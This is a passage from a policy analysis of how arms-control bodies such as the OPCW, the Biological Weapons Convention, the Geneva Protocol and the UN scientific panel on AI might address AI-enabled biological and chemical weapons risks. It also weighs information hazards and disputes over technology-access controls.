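The OPCW's politics were no calmer. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) is mostly about undeclared chemical weapons sites in Syria, growing allegations of chemical weapons use in Ukraine, and the conclusion of five European governments that Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a toxin. AI comes up in one paragraph near the end. The OPCW's AI study went ahead during these disputes, so political hostility alone cannot explain why the biological treaty has not had one.

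The results are still modest. In March 2026 the report still needed formal adoption by the full board and the Director-General's endorsement. Speaking for Germany, Korczynski (2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*) welcomed the creation of a post for an AI adviser but was still looking forward to "concrete steps" on the recommendations. The report had only just appeared, so it can hardly have led to the post, but the post does give somebody the job of following up. The OPCW has no more power than the biological treaty to make an AI company change a model.

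An institution can also lose support. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, writes that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that AI can help people design and make chemical weapons faster than the OPCW can regulate them. That may be right, but the OPCW at least has staff responsible for watching for such developments.

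The OPCW can already deal with toxins, which both treaties cover. The Director-General said in the same March statement that it makes no difference how a toxin is made, so a toxic protein designed with AI should count too. Governments could ask the chemical board to study such proteins without waiting for a new body in Geneva, but they could not ask it to cover viruses or bacteria.

### Other forums

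Some delegates have started to wonder whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The BioWeapons Prevention Project describes this talk as murmurings from individual delegates, not government positions. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism. Investigations of alleged use, and the scientific advice they need, would fit its remit.

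The Geneva Protocol would be a poor forum for AI risk. The main worry is that AI will help somebody develop a weapon, and the protocol deals only with use. Its ban on use in war also wouldn't cover a terrorist or a lone attacker. The protocol has no staff or regular meetings of its own, so governments would have to negotiate these from scratch. Countries that care about cooperation would probably stay away, because the move would remove the part of the bargain that benefits them. The suggestion may be more useful as a warning to governments holding out for better terms in Geneva that they could lose the cooperation mechanism altogether.

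The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with a strictly scientific and non-political mandate. It has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. The panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The panel took less time to be set up and publish this report than the Working Group has spent designing its science body.

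It is a useful source for diplomats who want to know how AI in general is changing. But it covers AI's effect on whole economies and societies, so biological weapons can only be a small part of its work, and it has no duty to advise the treaty's members. Unlike the Working Group, the General Assembly can take decisions by vote, so one country cannot block it. If the Working Group fails, governments could ask the Assembly to commission a study of AI and biology. The study could not interpret the treaty with any authority, but it could recommend safeguards for governments to adopt at home.

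### Possible harms

Raising AI risk in Geneva could prompt dangerous people to consider biological weapons. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on an al-Qaeda computer, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group's leaders had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept warning how simple they were to produce. Repeated public statements that AI makes such weapons easy to produce could have a similar effect, whether or not the statements are accurate.

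Discussing AI risk at the treaty's meetings probably adds little harm, because AI companies already publish assessments of biological risk and newspapers reach far more people than UN Web TV. A detailed study would be riskier than a speech, particularly if it explained which steps AI helps with most, so the proposed science body has good reason to hold some discussions in private and to check its reports for dangerous detail before posting them online. But speakers can explain the need for safeguards without describing how to make a biological weapon, so this risk is a weak reason to keep AI off the agenda.

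Restrictions on technology are more likely to cause trouble. If the United States and the EU let only approved users run the most capable biological AI models, and most of those users were in rich countries, a poorer state could complain that this broke the promise in Article X. *BWC Article X* (2025) observes that, because the article has no protocol or institution to support it, each state party interprets for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance. Both sides could therefore insist that they were right, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

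NTI reports that controls on transfers were still deeply contested at the August 2026 session. Outside experts who ask for controls on AI without offering anything on access are likely to worsen the dispute and could damage the cooperation needed to control outbreaks.

A fairer proposal would pair each restriction with a clear way for foreign laboratories to qualify, a deadline for an answer and a reason for any refusal. A laboratory in Kampala that wanted to use a restricted model for vaccine research would then at least know whom to ask. The chemical treaty's experts took a similar approach when they proposed twinning, and OPCW (2025) reports that the conference in Morocco stressed the need for all regions to share in AI's benefits.
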